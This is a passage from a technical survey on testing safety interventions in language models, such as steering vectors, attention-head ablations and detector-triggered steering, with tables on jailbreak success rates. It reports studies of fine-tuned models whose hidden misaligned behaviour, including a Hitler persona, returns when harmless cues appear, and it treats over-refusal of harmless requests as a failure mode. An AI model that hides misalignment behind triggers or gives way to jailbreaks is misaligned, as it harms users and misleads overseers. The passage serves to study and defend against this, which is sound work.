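One repair is to remove the part of the steering vector that overlaps with the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that this consistently reduced the effect on safety. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that it usually helped only a little, probably because refusal depends on more than one direction. They therefore search for the direction $r$ to project out of the steering vector, choosing the one that best restores refusals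 of harmful requests, subject to two limits:

$$\min_r\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}(r) \quad \text{with} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{effect}}(r) \le \varepsilon_e \;\text{ and }\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}(r) \le \varepsilon_f$$

The limit $\varepsilon_e$ keeps the model's answers close to those the original vector produced, so that steering still has its intended effect. The limit $\varepsilon_f$ prevents the model from refusing harmless requests more often. During the search, the weight on each limit rises when the current solution violates that limit and falls when the solution satisfies it.

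Li and Kasneci tried this on vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over these behaviours and seven test conditions, which included plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
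|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

In both Qwen models, the repaired vectors made the model safer than it was without steering. The repair also worked against three kinds of jailbreak that the search had not used. After the repair, the steering effect averaged 105% of its original size in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. Removing more directions was no better overall. For the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions instead of one lowered jailbreak success further but cut the steering effect by more than half.

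Li and Kasneci also tested what each limit contributes, using the corrigibility vector in Llama. The table shows changes from the model without steering.

| Vector | Harmful requests that succeed, points | Intended effect, on a scale of 0 to 10 | Harmless requests refused, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Repaired, both limits | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| Repaired, no limit on refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
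| Repaired, no limit on lost effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Repaired, neither limit | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without the limits, the search finds a vector that improves safety by about 2 points but makes the model refuse half of all harmless requests. A study that reported only how often harmful requests succeed would rank this vector as the best of the five.

A safety vector could need the same repair, since the one that Hazra and colleagues added to WizardMath increased harmful answers on three question sets. The limit on needless refusals would matter most there, because a safety vector is partly meant to make the model refuse. To protect harmless in-context learning, an overseer could add a third limit, on how much the vector changes answers to prompts that teach tasks such as antonyms. The search could probably include this limit, although each extra one leaves less room to restore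 safety.

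## Testing an intervention before relying on it

A low rate of harmful answers isn't enough to show that an intervention works. Each test in the table reveals a failure that the others can miss.

| Step | Test | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose components and settings on some prompts and test on others | The effect exists only on the prompts used to find it |
| 2 | Harmful demonstrations in several formats and numbers | The block works on only one kind of prompt |
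| 3 | Harmless tasks similar to the blocked one | The block responds to the topic or format, not the harm |
| 4 | Harmless tasks unlike the blocked one | The intervention damages in-context learning in general |
| 5 | Questions without demonstrations | The intervention damages ordinary abilities or the model's own caution |
| 6 | Fluency and needless refusals | Harmful answers are rare only because the text is broken or the model refuses everything |

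All six steps assume that the code makes the edit it is supposed to make, so the overseer should check that first.

### An audit of head ablations

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a mistake in an existing program for removing attention heads. In GPT-2 small, an attention layer joins the outputs $z_1$ to $z_{12}$ of its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_O$. The layer adds the result to the residual stream:

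$$\text{layer output} = W_O\,[z_1; z_2; \dots; z_{12}]$$

To remove head 3, the program has to set $z_3$ to zero before multiplying by $W_O$. The faulty program set a block of entries to zero after the multiplication, when $W_O$ had already mixed the heads.

In a made-up layer, two heads output the numbers 3 and 1, and $W_O$ turns these into their sum and difference, (4, 2). The correct way to remove the first head is to zero its output before $W_O$ is applied, which gives (1, −1), a result that depends only on the second head. Zeroing the first entry after $W_O$ is applied gives (0, 2), and the 2 still depends on both heads.

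Huang compared the two versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The model had to continue a repeated sequence of four random words, and each head was scored by how much removing it lowered the log-probability of the right word. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. Two lists of five heads drawn at random would also have none in common about 84% of the time, so the faulty version was about as useful as guessing. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no overlap.

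The same mistake is possible in any transformer that mixes its heads this way, though the size of the disagreement may differ. An overseer who made this mistake could try to remove the heads that carry a harmful task, see little change, and wrongly conclude that ablation doesn't work. A short automated test can catch the mistake. Huang's checks that the edit zeroes only the chosen head's part of the input to $W_O$, and that the model's output returns exactly to normal when the edit is switched off.

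### Accuracy near zero and near 100%

Huang also tested GPT-2 small on simple addition problems, and it got 0.0% of them right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task the model scored 99.5%, but accuracy there falls only if the right word is no longer the most probable. If removing a head lowers that word's probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the word is still the most probable and accuracy stays the same.

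Log-probability can still change in both cases, so Huang used it to score the heads. The log-probability averaged −7.44 nats for the addition answers and −0.83 nats for the copied words.

A harmless task won't reveal collateral damage from blocking if the model couldn't do the task to begin with, and it may hide the damage if it is too easy. Similarly, an intervention has nothing to block in a model that harmful demonstrations don't affect, and Liu and colleagues found no effect of such demonstrations in GPT-5.5.

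An overseer should report both accuracy and log-probability, because the two can move in opposite directions, as they did in some of Wang's ablations. Small increases in the correct answer's log-probability can fix many answers, while larger decreases on other prompts lower the average.

### Matched controls

Removing any group of heads may do some damage, so the effect of removing the chosen heads means little without a comparison. Huang chose the top five heads using 100 copying examples and measured the effect of removing them on 100 other examples. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model, and another 1,000 with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set.

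| Heads removed | Average effect on new examples | Range of the middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen five | 0.412 nats | |
| Random five | 0.029 nats | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random five from the same layers | 0.051 nats | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the random sets matched the chosen five. The comparison by layer is the more demanding test because four of the five are in the first two layers, where a change affects nearly everything the model computes afterwards.

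But a large effect on copying doesn't show that the heads are specific to copying. Their effect on copying was only 0.139 nats larger than their effect on addition, so intervening on them must have harmed addition by about 0.27 nats, two thirds as much as it harmed copying. Accuracy on addition could not have shown this harm. The difference of 0.139 is also not clearly larger than random heads give (p = 0.078), and it shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274) in a larger run with 500 examples per task. The heads chosen in DistilGPT2 did look specific, with a difference of 0.492 (p = 0.001).

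For blocking, this study's main gap is that Huang removed heads one at a time and averaged the effects. An overseer would remove them together, which can have a different effect if backup heads compensate, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes. The overseer should therefore also remove each random set of heads as a group. Huang used only zero ablation and two small, closely related models, so the numbers may not hold for current models.

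Controls can also show that a set of heads is too small. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how models with three to four billion parameters learn to use invented words as labels for sentences. About twenty heads carry the class of each sentence to the label after it, and together account for 64% to 92% of this effect. But removing six of them had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers.

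### Prompts for choosing and prompts for testing

An overseer makes many choices before the final test, such as which heads to remove, which layer to edit and how large to make $\alpha$. Each choice can overfit to the prompts used to make it. Suppose an overseer tries editing each of 20 layers, testing each edit on 100 prompts, and the true rate of harmful answers is 50% whichever layer is edited. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 edits will appear to lower the rate by about 9 points on average.

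The overseer can avoid this with three sets of prompts, using the first to find the heads, the second to choose the settings, and the third only once, for the final result. Wang's study has roughly this structure, with 192 prompts for finding candidate heads, 200 pairs of prompts for assigning their roles, and 500 prompts for the final ablations.

The final prompts should also use different wording. Huang's ranking of heads hardly changed between the two halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), but every example followed the same simple template. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits, which are sets of connected components that together perform a task, differed when the data was resampled and generalized poorly even to small changes in the data. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different templates activate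 different circuits, which a random split of prompts from one template would not reveal.

### Harmful demonstrations in several forms

The number of examples in the prompt can change the result unexpectedly. With examples of reckless financial advice, Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 40.6% of the time with two examples, 27.4% with 16 and 7.8% with 64, as it refused more often. Afonin and colleagues had found that misaligned answers became more common between two and 32 examples. Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples, so the choice of examples may explain the drop. An overseer who tested only prompts with 64 examples might credit the intervention with a rate that was already low, so every harmful prompt also needs to be run without the intervention.

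The effect of the examples also depends on how they are presented. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues presented the same harmful financial answers either as the model's own earlier turns or as the output of a software tool, and asked the model to continue in the same way. Gemini gave misaligned answers 52.4% of the time with earlier turns and 44.8% with tool output. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 35.2% and 1.0%. Tests on a model like Gemini should therefore include examples in tool output, especially if the intervention uses a vector from question-and-answer prompts, because function vectors depend on format.

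Tests should also vary the order of the demonstrations. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads that work against the most recent label. Removing them nearly tripled the model's preference for the right label, but left it biased toward whichever label came last. If the harmful examples always come first, an intervention with this side effect could appear to block the harmful task simply because it favors later labels.

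A test with too few prompts can miss failures, even when its result is perfect. Liu and colleagues calculate that their perfect result with the system message, from 105 answers per condition, is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.5%.

### Bringing back the original cues

A model can pass a test because the questions lack whatever triggers the harmful behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* shows this in versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on harmful data in ways meant to prevent emergent misalignment, such as mixing in good data or training on good data afterwards. The researchers asked these models standard questions, with and without a cue from the harmful data.

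| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | The sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, good chat data with 20% insecure code | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A request for teaching material | Near zero | 7.1% |
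| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | Answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |

The cues were harmless in themselves. The first model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time when the remark was about a fishing trip. In the last row, further training had removed most of the misaligned answers, but those that remained mostly came from two of the eight questions. An average can hide a failure like this, so the overseer should also report results for each question.

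A cue can even have the opposite meaning to the behaviour it brings back. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fit Hitler's biography, with a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. This line was meant to stop the persona from appearing elsewhere. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler. They did so nearly every time when the original line was present, and also at substantial rates when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. (All these questions kept a distinctive answer format from the training data.)

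These fine-tuned models store the harmful behaviour in their weights, but a similar gap can arise when the harmful demonstrations are in the prompt. An intervention might weaken the task enough to protect unrelated questions, but not questions that resemble the demonstrations. A test of an intervention should therefore include questions from the same domain as the demonstrations. Afonin and colleagues left such questions out.

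The matched questions in *Conditional misalignment* are a good template for testing an intervention. After a series of reckless financial answers, the overseer could ask the model what to do about boredom, and then what to do about boredom while waiting for the stock market to open. If only the second answer is reckless, the block is incomplete.

### Harmless tasks and ordinary questions

The harmless task closest to the harmful one keeps the same questions but replaces each reckless answer with a careful one. Liu and colleagues wrote such safe texts for another purpose and kept each within two words of the length of its harmful counterpart, so that length could not explain a difference. If an intervention changes the model's behaviour on these harmless prompts, it is probably responding to the topic or the format. A user who gives the model examples of good financial advice would then lose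 the benefit of those examples.

Tasks that seem unrelated also need testing, because they may use the same heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work on GPT-2 Medium in which two tasks with no wording in common shared about 78% of their most important heads. One task was to work out which person in a sentence receives an object, and the other was to recall the colour of an object from a list. The harmless set should therefore include quite different tasks, such as antonyms, translation and classification with arbitrary labels like "Foo" and "Bar". It also needs enough prompts to detect small losses in accuracy. With 100 prompts and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so a true loss of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

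When the model is asked questions without demonstrations, there is no task to block, so its answers should be about the same with and without the intervention. Large changes would be a sign of unintended damage. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) measures this kind of damage on ordinary text by replacing the outputs of selected heads and checking how well the model still predicts 10,000 web documents. This test takes little compute and measures general language ability, but it provides little evidence about safety.

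A safety test needs prompts on which the model could plausibly go wrong. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that a side effect shows up only on prompts where the affected behaviour could appear. Its test prompts include factual questions, creative writing and an angry complaint about an app that keeps crashing. An intervention that made a model less patient would probably pass a test of school mathematics but fail on the complaint.

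### Fluency and needless refusals

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods of making a model's answers express a chosen concept, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, how fluent it was and whether it addressed the request. The researchers also measured the models' knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the steering. Any activation method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also did more damage overall.

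The damage was often worse on prompts unlike the ones used to build the intervention. The table shows results in the smaller model for a simple steering vector. This vector, built from English prompts, is the difference between average activations with and without the concept.

| Change from the unsteered model, on a scale of 0 to 2 | English prompts | Prompts in four other languages |
|---|---|---|
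| Gain in expressing the concept | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Loss of relevance to the request | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Loss of fluency | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The intended effect was the same in the other languages, but the damage more than doubled. Of the 13 methods compared, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages, and nine reduced fluency more. These tests involved harmless concepts, but they are a good reason to check fluency on every kind of prompt used in the earlier steps.

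The measured rate of harmful answers can also depend heavily on how incoherent answers are handled. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini retrieved documents and asked it to follow their style, the misalignment rate over 256 answers was 2.7% with their coherence filter and 12.9% without it.

An automated judge can also miss harmful answers that are coherent. A person checked 16 answers that Gemini gave to attack prompts when it had no protective system message. Without knowing which condition each answer came from, the person found 14 misaligned, while the model judge had flagged only four. The sample deliberately included difficult cases, so it doesn't give the judge's overall error rate. Still, an overseer should hand-check some of the answers that the judge doesn't flag.

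Needless refusals are easy to count. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses 250 safe questions from XSTest and looks for standard refusal phrases, though this could miss an answer that avoids the question without using one of those phrases. As with steering, an ablation can lower the harmful rate just by making the model refuse more often. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) checked for this by applying the same head ablations to harmless instructions. Removing selected heads made the model comply with fewer harmful requests and mostly preserved its behaviour on the harmless ones. Scaling the heads' outputs down or up had weak and inconsistent effects, so a test at partial strength may not predict the effect of full removal.

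### Always on or switched on by a detector

Once the overseer has measured the benefit and the cost, the decision also depends on how common harmful prompts are. All the numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 prompts with demonstrations, 10 are harmful and 990 are harmless. The intervention blocks 40% of the harmful ones and costs 5 percentage points of accuracy on the rest. If it is always on, then

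$$\text{harmful answers stopped} = 10 \times 0.4 = 4$$
$$\text{harmless answers spoiled} = 990 \times 0.05 \approx 50$$

Now suppose that a detector examines each prompt first and switches the intervention on only when it raises an alarm. It catches 90% of harmful prompts (its recall) and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones:

$$\text{harmful answers stopped} = 10 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 = 3.6$$
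$$\text{harmless answers spoiled} = 990 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 \approx 2.5$$

With the detector, the overseer stops 10% fewer harmful answers but spoils 95% fewer answers. The number of answers spoiled for each harmful one stopped falls from about 12 to about 0.7.

The calculation assumes that every harmful prompt would produce a harmful answer if nothing stopped it, that a loss of 5 points means five spoiled answers per 100, and that nobody changes their prompts to avoid the detector. It also assumes that the intervention works equally well on the prompts the detector catches and the one it misses. This last assumption matters little here, because the detector can miss at most one of the four harmful answers that the intervention could stop, so the number actually stopped is between 3 and 4.

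The calculation also assumes that false alarms lose 5 points, as typical harmless prompts do, and this assumption matters much more. The detector might raise false alarms mainly on prompts that look like the harmful ones, such as examples of careful financial advice, and the intervention might do most of its damage on those same prompts. About 50 harmless prompts set off the detector, and the intervention would spoil about 50 if it were always on. In the worst case, these are the same prompts and the detector prevents none of the damage. The overseer should therefore measure the damage on the false alarms themselves.

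An overseer could instead refuse to answer whenever the detector raises an alarm. That would stop nine harmful answers and spoil up to 50 harmless ones, about as many as leaving the intervention always on would spoil. The intervention is better than refusal only if the overseer cares more about the roughly 47 harmless answers it saves than about the roughly five harmful ones it lets through.

Detectors of this kind exist. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several methods that read a model's activations to decide whether to steer it toward refusal, or how strongly. *PatchBench* (2026) compares steering that is always on with a version that switches on under a condition, using the same refusal vector in both. The researchers choose the detector's layer and threshold on validation prompts, by maximizing the F1 score:

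$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. This score depends on how common harmful prompts are. If half of the validation prompts were harmful, the invented detector would have a precision of 95% and an F1 score of 0.92. Among the 1,000 prompts, only 9 of about 58 alarms are correct, so its precision is 15% and its F1 score is 0.26. An overseer who chose the threshold on an evenly balanced set would probably accept too many false alarms in ordinary use.
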